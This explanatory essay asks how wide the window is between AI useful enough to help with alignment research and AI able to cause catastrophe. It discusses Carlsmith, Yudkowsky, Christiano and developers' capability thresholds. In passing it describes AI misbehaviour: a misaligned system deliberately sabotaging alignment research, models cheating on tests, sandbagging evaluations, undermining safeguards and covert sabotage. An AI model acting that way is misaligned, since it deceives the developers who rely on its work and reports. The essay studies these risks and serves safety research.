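# How wide the window is between usefully capable and dangerously capable AI

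## What is meant by a window between useful and dangerous AI?

The window between useful and dangerous AI is the range of capability in which a system can serve some stated purpose, such as research on making its successors safe, but cannot yet cause some stated harm, such as taking power away from the people who run it. Its lower edge is the point where a system becomes useful enough for the purpose, and its upper edge is the point where a system becomes able to cause the harm. Neither edge is defined until someone specifies the purpose and the harm, since even a spelling checker is useful for something and even a faulty medical chatbot can hurt a patient.

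"Capability" has a fairly settled meaning. *International AI Safety Report 2026* (Bengio, Clare and colleagues, 2026), a review that drew on over 100 experts, defines capabilities as the tasks or functions that a system can perform, and how competently it can perform them, in specific conditions. In the simplest picture, every AI system sits on a single line from weak to strong. The strongest systems at any date are called frontier models. The World Internet Conference's *Frontier AI Safety and Governance 2026* (2026) sets no fixed model size or amount of training computation for frontier AI, and lets the boundary move as the technology improves. The frontier therefore moves along the line over time, and what matters is whether it reaches the useful or the dangerous edge of the window first.

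### Which edge comes first

Take one purpose and one harm, and write *u* for the lower edge and *d* for the upper edge.

If *u* is lower than *d*, there is a window of width *d* − *u* in which AI systems can do the wanted work but cannot yet do the harm. If *u* equals *d*, there is no window, because the first system able to do the work can also do the harm. If *u* is higher than *d*, developers pass through a period in which their systems can do the harm but cannot yet do the work that might have protected against it, which is worse than gaining both abilities at once.

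The best-known version of the first case is the "sweet spot", which the philosopher Joe Carlsmith named in his March 2025 essay *AI for AI safety*. There, frontier AIs are capable enough to radically improve humanity's ability to handle the risks of AI, but don't have the option of disempowering humanity, given the precautions people have taken. He calls the denial that this sweet spot exists a "no sweet spot view". His diagram of that view puts the two edges in the same place, though he grants in a footnote that the power to disempower humanity might in principle arrive earlier.

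### Why plans for advanced AI depend on it

Several plans for getting through the arrival of very powerful AI assume that AI will become useful before it becomes dangerous. The most prominent would hand AI much of alignment research, the work of making AI systems reliably pursue what their developers or users intend. Carlsmith imagines AIs that produce new ideas in the field, criticise them, choose and run the experiments and interpret the results. Related plans would use AI to strengthen the world's defences, for example by finding and repairing security flaws in software, watching for other AIs acting without permission, or speeding up the development of cheap diagnostic tests against engineered diseases. Other plans aim to gain time. Forethought's *AI Tools for Existential Security* (2025) proposes tools that help people foresee problems and negotiate, and AI could also help build monitoring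 equipment that would let rival states or companies check that each is keeping to an agreed slowdown.

All of these plans call for AI to help before systems able to cause a catastrophe exist. Without a window, the plans become circular, because developers would have to solve the problem before they could use the tool meant to solve it. *What if AI companies only deploy their AIs for non-dangerous actions?*, a page in the online supplement to the book *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies* by Eliezer Yudkowsky and Nate Soares of the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, makes this objection. It says that an AI strong enough to help "would already need to be aligned, which defeats the purpose".

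The question matters a great deal in practice because people who doubt that the window exists tend to want a different policy. If AI cannot safely help with alignment until humans have made radical progress on their own, humans need a great deal of time, and the obvious way to get it is a long halt to frontier development. Carlsmith attributes roughly this view to the leadership of the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, along with the idea that humans may first need to enhance their own intelligence. He thinks it would be foolish to give up on AI labour now, though he grants that no one can be sure a sweet spot exists or would last.

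The question goes back at least to a written conversation in September 2021, in which Richard Ngo and Eliezer Yudkowsky disagreed over whether AIs could help solve alignment before any AI tried to take over the world. Yudkowsky called the underlying difficulty the "safe-but-useless" tradeoff, and gave a sponge as an example of something perfectly safe but no help.

### Many abilities, many windows

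The single line is a simplification that misleads when applied to real systems. A person who can do hard mathematics can usually count the objects in a photograph, but AI systems break such expectations often enough that Bengio and colleagues call their capabilities "jagged". A "capability profile" describes how strong a system is at each kind of task, instead of giving one overall score. The first edition of their review, the *International AI Safety Report* (2025), uses this term and warns that AI profiles differ significantly from human ones.

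An invented AI agent called Heron illustrates the consequences. An AI agent is a system that pursues a goal over many steps, uses tools and acts on its surroundings with little human oversight. (*The AI Agent Index* (2025) notes that no definition of the term is widely accepted, but most are close to this one.) The table gives Heron's level in four abilities on a made-up scale from 0 to 10, and the levels it would need for two useful tasks and two harmful ones. A dash means that the task does not depend on that ability.

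| Ability | Heron's level | Useful: repair public software | Useful: run alignment experiments alone | Harmful: break into a defended network alone | Harmful: guide a novice to a pathogen |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Writing code | 7 | 6 | 7 | 6 | – |
| Finding security flaws | 6 | 5 | – | 6 | – |
| Planning over weeks | 4 | – | 5 | 6 | – |
| Laboratory biology | 3 | – | – | – | 6 |

Heron can repair public software and can do neither of the harmful things, so it is inside the window for software repair, whichever of the two harms is considered. For alignment experiments it is still below the lower edge, because its planning score is one point too low.

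Suppose the developer then releases a second version of Heron with planning raised to 5. This version can run alignment experiments but still cannot break into a defended network. A third version, with planning at 6, can do both. The window before the network attack has now closed for both software repair and alignment research, but the window before the pathogen remains open because nobody has improved Heron's biology. If the developer had instead raised biology to 6 and left planning at 4, the pathogen would have come within reach before the alignment experiments did. The order of the edges can therefore depend on what developers choose to train as well as on the tasks themselves.

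Each pairing of a useful task with a harm therefore has its own window, and "the window" means the one for whichever pairing a writer cares about. Carlsmith similarly suggests that AIs might become good enough to help rivals coordinate at a lower level of capability than alignment research requires. The table assumes that the four abilities can rise separately, which is contentious. Yudkowsky's side holds that they mostly cannot at the levels that matter.

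Researchers have no established scale for placing AI systems between useful and dangerous, so they use capability evaluations, which test what a system can and cannot do. *A Conceptual Framework for AI Capability Evaluations* (2025) distinguishes competence, or having an ability, from performance, or successfully displaying it. The distinction matters at both the useful and the dangerous threshold, because a system that fails a test may lack the ability, or the testers may have failed to bring it out.

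A common measure in these evaluations is the time horizon, the length of task, in skilled-human time, that a model completes at a given success rate, usually 50%. If a model finishes half of the tasks that take a skilled programmer eight hours, its 50% time horizon for programming is eight hours. The eight hours describe the difficulty of the task, and the model itself might take twenty minutes or two days. The horizon is shorter at an 80% success rate, so a time horizon is hard to interpret without its success rate. It also depends on the kind of task tested, so an eight-hour horizon in programming doesn't establish the model's horizon in biology.

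Uplift is how much more a person can do with an AI than with other available tools. Bengio and colleagues describe uplift studies, in which researchers compare people who have access to an AI with a baseline, such as people who have only the internet. If novices do no better at a laboratory protocol with Heron than with a search engine, Heron's uplift on that protocol is zero, however expert its answers sound. The concept suits harms in which a person acts and the AI assists, such as the pathogen in the table. Harms in which the AI acts alone, such as the network attack, require testing the AI by itself. Uplift is also a sensible measure of usefulness, since a system that doubles an alignment researcher's output may be worth having long before it can replace one.

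### Three senses of "wide"

Writers who call the window wide or narrow may mean a range of capability, a length of calendar time or an amount of useful work. Heron shows how much these measures can differ.

Measured in capability, the window between being able to run alignment experiments and being able to carry out the network attack is one point wide, from planning level 5 to level 6, if other abilities stay the same. The width depends on what the tasks demand and on the state of the world when someone attempts them. If defenders improve their networks so that a successful attack needs planning at level 8, the upper edge rises and the window becomes three points wide, with no change in Heron. For this reason, Carlsmith includes such precautions in his definition, and he adds that AI labour can help raise the upper edge.

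In calendar time, the window lasts (*d* − *u*)/*g* months, where *g* is the number of capability points gained per month. At a quarter of a point per month, Heron's developer crosses the one-point window in four months. The formula assumes that *g* is constant, and it may well not be. A system good enough to do alignment research is probably good enough to do research on building stronger AI, and if Heron doubles the pace of that research, the four months become two. Restraint can make the window last longer without moving either edge. A developer that stops at planning level 5 can stay inside the window for as long as neither it nor its competitors advance. Carlsmith argues on these grounds that, if the world can manage only a limited amount of restraint, the best place to use it may be inside the sweet spot, where each month gained comes with strong AI help. He also acknowledges the objection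 that a plan to advance quickly to the edge of danger and then stop gives people reason to doubt that anyone will stop in time.

The amount of useful work done in the window depends on more than time. An instance is one running copy of a model, and a developer can run many at once. If 1,000 instances of Heron each match a researcher's daily output for 120 days, they produce 120,000 researcher-days of work, or 500 researcher-years at 240 working days a year. If the company assigns 5% of the instances to alignment and the rest to products and to building the next model, alignment gets 25 researcher-years. If people can confirm that only a fifth of the results are sound, it gets five. Carlsmith's worries include both insufficient investment and an inability to get good work from the models and check it. Either could waste a window that was comfortable in both capability and time.

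Claims in the literature about one of these measures don't settle the others. AI companies could rush through the window in weeks even if it spans a broad range of capability, and a broad range doesn't guarantee that anyone will do much alignment research there. Of the three, the plans described above ultimately depend on the amount of alignment research done.

### Ability, tendency and passive safety

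Both edges of the window concern what a system can do. What it tends to do is a separate question, which researchers call propensity. *Capabilities Ain't All You Need* (2026) defines propensities as "systematic tendencies in model behaviour" and includes biases, style and risk aversion among them. Bengio and colleagues define alignment as the propensity of an AI to use its capabilities in line with human intentions, values or norms.

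One way to study a model's propensity to cause harm separately from its capability is to simulate the capability. *PropensityBench* (2025) gives a model a task and stand-in tools that simulate dangerous capabilities, then applies pressure to complete the task. Because the tools supply the capability, the test bears on whether the model uses them. *The 2026 Singapore Consensus on Global AI Safety Research Priorities* (2026) notes that forecasting actual harm requires information about both capability and propensity, and cautions that the science of measuring either is not yet fully mature.

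A system is passively safe if it is too weak to do serious harm, whatever its aims. The second version of Heron is passively safe with respect to the network attack because it could not carry out the attack even if its aims were terrible. The third version could carry out the attack, so it has left the window, even though it may never attack because its training gave it no inclination to. Carlsmith calls the region beyond the window's upper edge the "spicy zone". Useful work can continue there, but people depend on the AIs choosing not to do serious harm that they could do.

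A window appeals to people who plan around one because a mistake about a system's aims is survivable inside it, so developers can use the system before they know how to verify its aims. But the window protects only against the stated harm. A passively safe system can still do bad work, and one whose aims conflict with its developers' might deliberately do poor alignment research while performing well on other tasks, which Carlsmith calls differential sabotage.

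A short list of permitted actions does not make a system passively safe either. According to *What if AI companies only deploy their AIs for non-dangerous actions?*, senior figures in AI suggested years ago that a highly persuasive AI could be limited to talking, and could persuade politicians to ban dangerous AI development. The page argues that superhuman persuasion would require detailed models of people and skill at manipulating them, and that the AI would still have those abilities after the conversation ended. The proposal limited only how the AI would use them.

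## How much must an AI be able to do before it helps enough?

The lower edge of the window depends on what people want AI to do. Four standards of "useful enough" recur in the debate. From least to most demanding, they are that an AI can speed up human alignment researchers, carry out well-specified research tasks under supervision, do all of alignment research at least as well as top human experts, or enable an act that stops anyone else from building a catastrophic AI. Two people can agree about everything a system can do and still disagree about whether it has reached the lower edge, because they are applying different standards.

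### From assistant to expert researcher

An assistant needs the fewest abilities. It has to write and debug code, summarise papers, suggest ideas and point out mistakes, and it can be wrong fairly often as long as checking its suggestions takes less time than working without them. It doesn't need to plan a project or know which questions matter, because the researcher does that. The alignment researcher Paul Christiano considers this kind of help important in *Where I agree and disagree with Eliezer*, a 2022 reply to Yudkowsky. He expects AIs to generate ideas, recognise problems with them and propose changes, at first only in small ways, well before they can double the pace of AI research.

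Supervised research requires more of an AI. Someone else still chooses the goal and the measure of success, but the AI has to form hypotheses, run experiments, interpret the results and recover when something fails, perhaps over days. *Automated Researchers Can Mitigate Well-characterized Alignment Failures* (2026), a study on the research blog of the AI company Anthropic, describes agents doing this kind of work. The agents looked for training methods that would reduce ten known faults in a model, including deception and sycophancy (telling users what they want to hear), without making it less capable. The researchers warn that their results cover only faults that public benchmarks or automated auditing tools can measure, and may not carry over to open-ended research. Carlsmith argues in an April 2025 essay on automating alignment research that automating only the experimental side would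 still be a huge win.

The standard he cares most about is the "alignment MVP" (minimum viable product), a term he takes from Jan Leike, who worked on alignment at OpenAI. An alignment MVP safely performs every cognitive task in alignment research at least as well as top human experts. Besides running experiments, it would have to choose the questions, invent new concepts and judge whether a mass of evidence shows that a system is safe.

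Carlsmith defends this standard by comparing it with humans doing all the work themselves. Building an alignment MVP is no harder than building an aligned superintelligence, an AI far beyond human ability that reliably does what people intend. So if unaided humans could build the superintelligence, they could build the MVP too, and it would then do the remaining work much faster than they could. They might also be able to build the MVP even if they couldn't build the superintelligence. OpenAI adopted a similar plan in 2023. AXRP's podcast interview *Superalignment with Jan Leike* (2023) describes a new team under Leike and Ilya Sutskever that aimed, within four years, to build a trustworthy, human-level automated alignment researcher and use it to solve the rest of the problem.

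An alignment MVP can still depend on people, since human supervision could remain part of what keeps it safe. Carlsmith allows that even unlimited expert-level research might not make superintelligence safe, in which case humanity would have to refrain from building it or find ways to enhance human researchers first.

### The pivotal act

Yudkowsky thinks all of this sets the bar too low. In 2022 he published a list of reasons to expect advanced AI to kill everyone, and points 5 to 7 are about what an AI would have to do to prevent that. Chips are everywhere and researchers keep improving and publishing algorithms, so he guesses that two years after the leading developer becomes able to destroy the world, five others will be able to as well.

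If a careful developer builds only a weak system, it harms nobody, but it doesn't stop the next developer from building a stronger one some months later. Limiting a strong system to harmless tasks usually doesn't stop the next developer either.

Yudkowsky concludes that someone must use AI for a pivotal act, his term for one large action that stops anyone else from building a catastrophic AI. His example is burning all GPUs, the chips developers use to train AI. He doesn't recommend this, and he thinks it would take slightly more power than a real pivotal act. He chose an example he could disown because every pivotal act he knows of is outside what people will discuss in respectable politics.

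Yudkowsky's last step is to deny that there are any "pivotal weak acts", which an AI could perform while still too weak to be dangerous. If such an act required only ordinary abilities, people could do it now. They can't, because the developers they would have to stop are roughly as capable as they are and don't want to be stopped. An AI that succeeds where people fail must work out things that people could not, and he holds that a system that powerful is not passively safe. He adds that nobody has named a counterexample. Using GPT-4, a 2023 model, to spread scientifically literate arguments on Twitter would be "cool", he says, but it wouldn't prevent anyone from building anything.

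If Yudkowsky is right, any AI capable enough for this purpose is already dangerous, and there is no window. But it's questionable whether everything people can't do requires a dangerous mind. Some tasks, such as checking every line of the world's important software for security flaws, are beyond people because there are too few people to do them. A large number of modestly capable AIs might manage that. Yudkowsky would presumably answer that fixing software doesn't stop the next developer either, so the dispute returns to whether anything short of stopping the next developer counts as helping enough.

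Christiano thinks AI can help enough without a pivotal act, a notion he calls misguided. Aligned AIs can advance alignment research, demonstrate convincingly that unaligned AI is dangerous, and use up the "free energy" that an unaligned AI might otherwise have grown explosively on. By "free energy" he seems to mean easy opportunities for gaining resources and influence. Each of these contributions lowers the risk somewhat, and none has to be enough alone. He also objects to pivotal acts on political grounds. A laboratory strong enough to restrict the world's computers by force could dictate anything else it liked, and governments would rightly see it as a threat to their existence. He thinks ordinary policy influence is more promising, even though success would be unusual by historical standards.

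Whether partial help from AI is enough depends on how high the risk is to begin with. Suppose, for illustration, that the chance of catastrophe is 10% in each of ten dangerous years. Humanity then survives with probability 0.9¹⁰, or about 35%. If AI help halves both the yearly risk and the number of dangerous years, survival rises to 0.95⁵, or about 77%, without a pivotal act. If the yearly risk is instead 90%, the same help raises survival from practically zero to 0.55⁵, or about 5%. Catastrophe is still about 95% likely, so people who expect risk this high will look for a pivotal act that ends the danger outright.

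Each side therefore has to make assumptions about the world as well as about AI. Yudkowsky has to assume that one uncontrolled system is enough to kill everyone, even where many capable and well-behaved systems already exist, and that neither evidence nor regulation will restrain the last careless developer. Christiano has to assume that abilities will improve gradually, so that no system gets far ahead of the defences that slightly weaker ones have helped to build. He also needs careless developers to adopt the safety methods that careful ones discover, or governments to make them. Unlike Yudkowsky, he believes that AI will become very useful before it becomes catastrophically dangerous.

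Christiano's list of agreements with Yudkowsky makes some of this harder to believe. He accepts that the world might respond unproductively even to a risk everyone acknowledged, and that agreements not to build something have often failed even when the stakes were clear. His reply is a strong argument against the claim that only a single decisive act can help, but a weaker reason to expect that the partial contributions will be large enough.

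### Why partial automation has a ceiling

How large they can be depends partly on arithmetic. Take a project whose steps follow one another, let AI take over a fraction *f* of the work, and let it do that share *s* times as fast as people did. If the project used to take one unit of time, the human share still takes 1 − *f* and the AI's share now takes *f*/*s*. The speed-up of the whole is

*S* = 1 / ((1 − *f*) + *f*/*s*)

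Computer scientists call this Amdahl's law and use it for programs that can run only partly in parallel. *The Novelty Bottleneck* (2026) applies it to AI agents, treating the novel part of a project as the part that more agents can't shorten, because people must think it through themselves.

If AI does half the work 50 times as fast, *S* is 1/(0.5 + 0.01), or about 2. If it does 80% of the work at that speed, *S* is 1/(0.2 + 0.016), or about 4.6. The table gives these and a few other cases.

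| Share of work automated | AI 5 times as fast | AI 50 times as fast | AI infinitely fast |
|---|---|---|---|
| 50% | 1.7 | 2.0 | 2 |
| 80% | 2.8 | 4.6 | 5 |
| 95% | 4.2 | 14.5 | 20 |

When an AI automates 50% of the work, making it ten times faster gains almost nothing, while extending its share to 95% gains a great deal. Once an assistant is reasonably fast, then, the range of work it can do matters more than its speed. Large time savings on particular tasks are therefore weak evidence about research as a whole. METR's *Exploratory transcript analysis for estimating time savings from coding agents* (2026) estimated that AI cut the time seven technical staff at METR, a non-profit that evaluates AI systems, spent on tasks where they used a coding agent by a factor of between 1.5 and 13. Its author believes that their true productivity gain was substantially lower.

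The formula can also underestimate the speed-up, because it holds the mixture of tasks fixed. METR (2026) gives the example of an engineer who divides the day equally between documents and code changes. When AI makes the code changes five times as fast, the formula gives a speed-up of 1.67. But the engineer will probably now make more code changes. If the value of a day's work is the square root of documents times code changes, the day becomes worth 2.24 times as much. METR therefore treats the formula's answer as a lower bound for someone who allocates time well.

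Kwa (2026), a METR researcher giving his own opinion, used similar reasoning to argue that code is not a strict bottleneck in AI research. Anthropic had reported that its contributors merged eight times as much code per day in the second quarter of 2026 as in 2021–2024. If coding used to take half of a researcher's time, and extra code were worthless without a matching increase in other work, researchers would have had no reason to more than double their code output. In Kwa's simplest model, a researcher's total output instead rises by a factor of √8, or about 2.8. He acknowledges that AI may write longer code for the same job, or code that nobody would have bothered to write before, and colleagues at METR disagree with him. If most of the extra code has little value, the strict bottleneck model could still be roughly right.

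Tadepalli (2026), in *Efficiency vs Capability in the Intelligence Explosion*, gives the ceiling for AI research when tasks can partly stand in for one another. With unlimited AI labour, the ceiling is (1 − *f*)^(−1/(1 − σ)), where *f* is the share of research that is automated and σ measures how readily more of one kind of work makes up for less of another. When σ is zero, this is the familiar 1/(1 − *f*). With Tadepalli's value of 0.61, the ceiling rises from 2 to about 5.9 for half-automated research, and from 5 to about 62 for 80% automation. These large increases depend on σ, which nobody has measured well for alignment research.

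Other limits apply however researchers divide their time. Bengio and colleagues point out that the goals of real research can be unclear, and that researchers may wait a long time to learn whether a new algorithm improved a model. Experiments also need computing power. Using a formula from the AI safety researcher Ryan Greenblatt, Kwa estimates that his 2.8-fold gain in researcher output would speed up AI research overall by a factor of only about 1.8. The need for computing power may slow alignment research less, since Carlsmith notes that alignment experiments often require much less of it than capabilities research does.

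### Research that people can check and research that they can't

The harder question for alignment is how far *f* can rise, which depends on which parts of the research people can check. Carlsmith sorts research by how people evaluate it. Some work aims to improve a number, such as a model's score on a test of honesty. Some resembles ordinary science, in which people judge whether an experiment was well designed and whether the explanation predicts new results. The rest is what he calls conceptual research, which people evaluate mainly by thinking and arguing about it. His standard examples are philosophy and futurism, fields where people disagree persistently. Einstein's theory of relativity would not count as conceptual research, even though its concepts were bold, because people could test it with mathematics and experiments.

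Alignment research includes all of these kinds of work. Reducing how often a model cheats on tests means improving a number, and much work on the internal workings of models is ordinary science. Deciding which future dangers to prepare for, or whether evidence from weak systems applies to strong ones, is conceptual work, at least until a stronger system exists to test the answer on.

In *Automated alignment is harder than you think*, Bowkis, Buhl and colleagues (2026) at the UK's AI Security Institute similarly separate "crisp" tasks, which have clear criteria for success, from "fuzzy" ones, on which reasonable experts may disagree. Some fuzzy tasks are easy to judge, such as deciding whether a picture shows a bus. They worry about the ones that are "hard to supervise", meaning that human judgement about them is systematically flawed.

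An AI is less likely to become good at such tasks, because developers train it on people's judgements. When those judgements are systematically wrong, the AI learns to produce work that persuades people, and its remaining errors are concentrated where reviewers are least likely to notice them. Later experiments expose such mistakes in most sciences, but Bowkis and colleagues argue that in alignment they may come to light only after someone has relied on the mistaken work to deploy a misaligned system.

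Their example of combining evidence shows how this could happen without any faulty experiments. An AI writes ten papers, each giving evidence that the AI's successor has no hidden aims. Suppose each paper's method would miss hidden aims three times in ten. If the methods fail independently, the chance that all ten miss is about six in a million. If all ten rely on the same wrong theory of how models behave, the chance could be close to three in ten. Somebody has to judge which case is closer to the truth, and there is no benchmark for that judgement.

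Assistants and supervised agents leave such decisions to people. That limits the damage from the AI's bad judgement, but it keeps *f* down. Research on capabilities may not face the same limit. A commenter on Carlsmith's essay *Can we safely automate alignment research* argues that capabilities research may be easier to automate than alignment research, because it can ultimately rely on objective measures such as revenue, whereas people have to rely on their own fallible judgement to evaluate alignment.

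Suppose that unaided researchers would need 48 months to get from today's systems to dangerous ones. By the formula, automating 80% of capabilities research at 50 times human speed cuts that to about 10 months. If AI can automate only half of alignment research at the same speed, alignment gets about 20 months' worth of human-pace progress in that time, compared with 48 without AI. An AI that doubles the speed of alignment research can thus leave alignment less advanced when dangerous systems arrive, if it speeds up capabilities research more. A lower edge set at "speeds up researchers" should probably also account for how much the AI speeds up capabilities research.

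Christiano is more optimistic about checking. He says that verification is much easier than generation in virtually every field of research and development, and he sees no reason for alignment to be different. In the comments on *A minimal viable product for alignment*, Leike's proposal for an AI that would speed up alignment research, one reply is that the fields where checking is easy share foundations that alignment doesn't yet have. Another is that recognising good work can be much easier than producing it, even if it isn't trivial. Even if checking is easier, it may not be reliable enough when one accepted error could be catastrophic.

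Carlsmith suggests using the checkable research to improve the rest. Automated researchers could test ways of helping people judge work beyond their expertise. For example, developers could keep recent results in string theory out of an AI's training data, then see whether physicists from other fields can use the AI to reach the same results. Tests like this are harder to design for philosophy or forecasting, where the right answer is often unavailable, though philosophers agree fairly well on what counts as a good argument.

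The lower edge of the window then depends on how much conceptual work it takes to build an alignment MVP. Carlsmith is cautiously optimistic that people could do most of that work themselves, with AI doing much of the experimental work. In that case, supervised research may be useful enough to begin with. If an alignment MVP requires major conceptual advances that people can't make alone, they would need AI help with the research they can't check, and that help would have to come from an AI less capable than the alignment MVP.

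## At what point does an AI count as dangerous?

Whether an AI that falls short of the alignment MVP would be safe to use depends on which harm people want to rule out. Writers on AI risk use "dangerous" for at least four things: giving large uplift to human attackers, doing serious damage on its own, building a much stronger successor, and disempowering humanity. Each meaning gives the window a different upper edge.

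### Four notions of danger

An AI needs the least capability to be dangerous when it helps a human attacker, because the attacker supplies the aim, the money, the physical work and the persistence. The AI only has to supply the knowledge or labour that the attacker lacks. It can help a novice with things any trained specialist knows, but it has to be close to the best people in the field to help a well-funded team of specialists much. The level of capability that counts as dangerous is therefore much lower for helping novices than for helping experts.

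To do serious damage on its own, an AI has to complete a whole operation, including the parts it is bad at. *Harmonizing AI Safety Thresholds* (Anterola, Ball and colleagues, 2026) relies on a simulated 32-step attack on a corporate network. An AI that got each step right 90% of the time and couldn't recover from mistakes would finish about 3% of its attacks. At 98% per step, it would finish about 52%. A modest gain in reliability can therefore take an AI from almost never succeeding to succeeding about half the time. It could do this damage without hostile aims, since it might be following a single instruction from a criminal or pursuing a badly chosen goal.

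Building a much stronger successor takes research skill and a great deal of computing power, but not necessarily any skill at attacking anything. Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2026), the company's voluntary framework for catastrophic risks, counts faster AI research as a danger, though it isn't a harm in itself, because it could make every other dangerous ability develop very quickly.

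To disempower humanity, an AI system would have to overcome people who control the power stations, data centres and armies, and who may have other AIs on their side. It would probably need to be strong at hacking, persuasion and long-term planning, and it would need people or machines to act for it in the physical world. Nobody can test for this ability directly, so claims about it rely on argument and on tests of the individual skills involved.

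Some of the ordering follows from the definitions. An AI that can carry out an attack alone can also help a person carry it out, so for any one kind of attack, uplift arrives no later than autonomous damage. An AI that can disempower humanity can also do serious damage, so disempowerment comes no earlier than either. The ability to build a successor has no fixed place in this order, because an AI that is excellent at AI research might be poor at hacking. This ability may matter most for timing, since a system too weak to disempower humanity could close whatever was left of the window by quickly building a successor that is strong enough.

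Carlsmith's sweet spot ends at disempowerment, the highest of these thresholds, and Yudkowsky's argument about pivotal acts also concerns systems that could kill everyone. Developers mostly set their thresholds lower, so a company's announcement that a model has crossed one doesn't show that the sweet spot is over. A wide window before disempowerment also offers little reassurance to someone who worries mainly about an engineered pandemic.

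### What the developers' thresholds cover

A capability threshold is a level of ability that a developer has said in advance will trigger stronger safeguards. The table paraphrases three companies' thresholds. Anthropic's come from its July 2026 policy. OpenAI's come from its *Preparedness Framework* (2025), and Google DeepMind's from version 3.0 of its Frontier Safety Framework (September 2025), as Anterola and colleagues quote them.

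| Danger | Anthropic | OpenAI | Google DeepMind |
|---|---|---|---|
| Known chemical or biological weapons | Significantly helps people with basic technical training to make and use them | Gives novices meaningful help in creating known threats | Gives low- to medium-resourced actors uplift that adds expected harm "at severe scale" |
| Novel chemical or biological weapons | Replaces the scarce specialists that a well-resourced team would otherwise need | Enables an expert to develop a highly dangerous new threat, or completes the production cycle without people | No separate threshold |
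| Cyberattacks | No threshold | High: removes bottlenecks to attacks, for example by automating them against reasonably hardened targets. Critical: finds and exploits unknown flaws in many hardened critical systems, or devises and executes novel attacks from a broad goal | Gives uplift with high-impact attacks that adds expected harm "at severe scale" |
| AI R&D automation | Could replace all research staff at competitive cost, or AI progress doubles largely because of automation | Produces a new generation of model in a fifth of the time it took in 2024, sustained for several months | Has sped up AI development substantially beyond historical rates |

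OpenAI mostly defines its thresholds by what a model can do, while Google DeepMind defines them by what would happen in the world as a result. Anterola and colleagues point out that the same model could therefore meet OpenAI's High cyber threshold without meeting Google DeepMind's. The companies also measure uplift against different baselines. OpenAI compares its biological uplift with the tools available in 2021, and Anthropic suggests comparing novel weapons uplift with a world that has only the best AI models of 2023. A fixed past date is stricter than a baseline that moves with the technology. If developers measured uplift against whatever is available today, each new model would look harmless next to similar ones competitors had already released.

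The most obvious gap in Anthropic's list is cyberattacks. Earlier versions of its policy described the danger without settling on a threshold, and version 3.0 (February 2026) dropped the category. Anthropic does have a threshold for misaligned AI in high-stakes settings, which has no direct counterpart in OpenAI's list. It applies to systems that people rely on heavily, that have extensive access to sensitive assets, and that could plausibly carry out sabotage that makes a later global catastrophe much more likely. This is the closest thing in either company's list to a warning threshold for disempowerment, though it is lower because the sabotage only has to make a catastrophe more likely. In its *Risk Report* (August 2026), Anthropic argued that its models were unlikely to have strong covert capabilities, but listed the possibility that they were stronger than it believed as a limitation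 of that argument.

OpenAI treats several abilities that could make an autonomous AI dangerous as subjects for research. According to its *Updating our Preparedness Framework*, these include working alone for long periods, copying itself, undermining safeguards and deliberately underperforming on tests. OpenAI covers persuasion under other policies. A critical review, *OpenAI rewrote its Preparedness Framework*, objects that cyber capability is the only category that triggers safeguards against misalignment.

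Even that trigger is in dispute. Fortune's *AI safety experts say OpenAI's rogue models may mean the company has* (2026) describes OpenAI's position that the extra safeguards apply only when a model has both high cyber risk (it is a capable hacker) and long-range autonomy (it can work alone for extended periods).

Google DeepMind sets only one level for cyber and one for biology, so its list doesn't distinguish a system that helps a novice from one that could replace a world-class expert. It also doesn't specify how much faster AI development must be to count as "substantially" faster.

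None of these lists is settled. According to Axios' *OpenAI to rewrite its safety rules post-Hugging Face* (2026), OpenAI was rewriting its framework in August 2026. Anthropic separates the safeguards it plans to adopt from stricter ones it recommends to the whole industry, and says it cannot commit to those on its own. A company can therefore declare that a model has passed a threshold and still go ahead without the protections it thinks the threshold calls for.

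### Turning capability into expected harm

Anterola and colleagues propose common minimum thresholds that outsiders could check. For misuse, their basic quantity is expected harm per year:

*E*[*H*] = *N* × *P* × *h*

Here *N* is the number of attempts in a year, *P* is the chance that an attempt succeeds, and *h* is the harm done by each success. They estimate that before AI, password phishing had 80 million attempts a year, a 10% success rate and $10,000 of harm per success, or $80 billion a year. They divide cybercrime into ten such pathways, repeat the calculation with AI, and add up the differences. Then they multiply the total by a factor for how the developer releases the model. The factor is 1 for a public service, less for restricted access, and possibly more than 1 if anyone can download the model and remove its safeguards.

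For a model at the level of Claude Mythos Preview, which Anthropic announced in April 2026, the additional harm under public access comes to about $68 billion a year. A definition of catastrophic risk in California's law SB 53 uses a threshold of $1 billion. To keep the additional harm below that threshold, restrictions would have to cut exposure to about 1.5% of its level under public access. Only limiting the model to use inside the company clearly keeps the harm below $1 billion.

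Anterola and colleagues describe their parameter values as their own illustrative estimates. The total scales with a worldwide cybercrime figure of $500 billion, which has a 90% interval of $100 billion to $1 trillion. About 73% of the added harm comes from phishing, fraud and common malware, and the calculation doesn't account for defenders' use of AI against these crimes. Without that share, the total would still be about $18 billion. A more basic limitation is that the $1 billion in the law refers to a single incident, while the $68 billion is the total for a year of mostly small crimes. A large rise in fraud is a serious harm, but it sets a different upper edge for the window than an attack that blacks out a country.

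Their proposed cyber threshold is based on the 32-step network attack, not the dollar figure. A developer would have to strengthen its safeguards once a model completes the whole attack at a rate distinguishable from zero, within a budget of 100 million tokens (the fragments of text that a model reads and writes). No model released before 2026 had done this, but Mythos Preview succeeded in six of ten attempts. Higher levels would cover finding unknown flaws without help and breaking into hardened targets from start to finish. The budget has to be fixed because success rises with the number of tokens used, so a model that fails ten times at 100 million tokens might succeed with more.

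The threshold would be easier to cross than it looks. To guard against a fluke, Anterola and colleagues require the lower end of an exact confidence interval for the completion rate to be above zero. But a single success always puts the lower end above zero, however many attempts fail. A model that truly succeeds 1% of the time would have about a 10% chance of crossing the threshold in ten attempts and a 63% chance in a hundred. The number of attempts therefore partly determines whether a model crosses the threshold, so it matters that they insist on fixing that number in advance.

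The method does not yet work for biology. A biological attack also has a sequence of stages (planning, acquiring materials, enhancing the agent, formulating it, delivering it and evading detection), and the chance of success is again the product of the chances at each stage. AI helps most with planning and parts of enhancement, while the stages that need materials or hands-on skill hold attackers back. If a novice has a 30% chance of succeeding at planning and a 1% chance of completing all the other stages, the overall chance is 0.3%. An AI that raises the planning figure to 90% triples the overall chance, but the novice still fails more than 99 times in 100. Anterola and colleagues would therefore ignore an increase, however large as a ratio, unless it came mainly from the stages that currently stop attackers.

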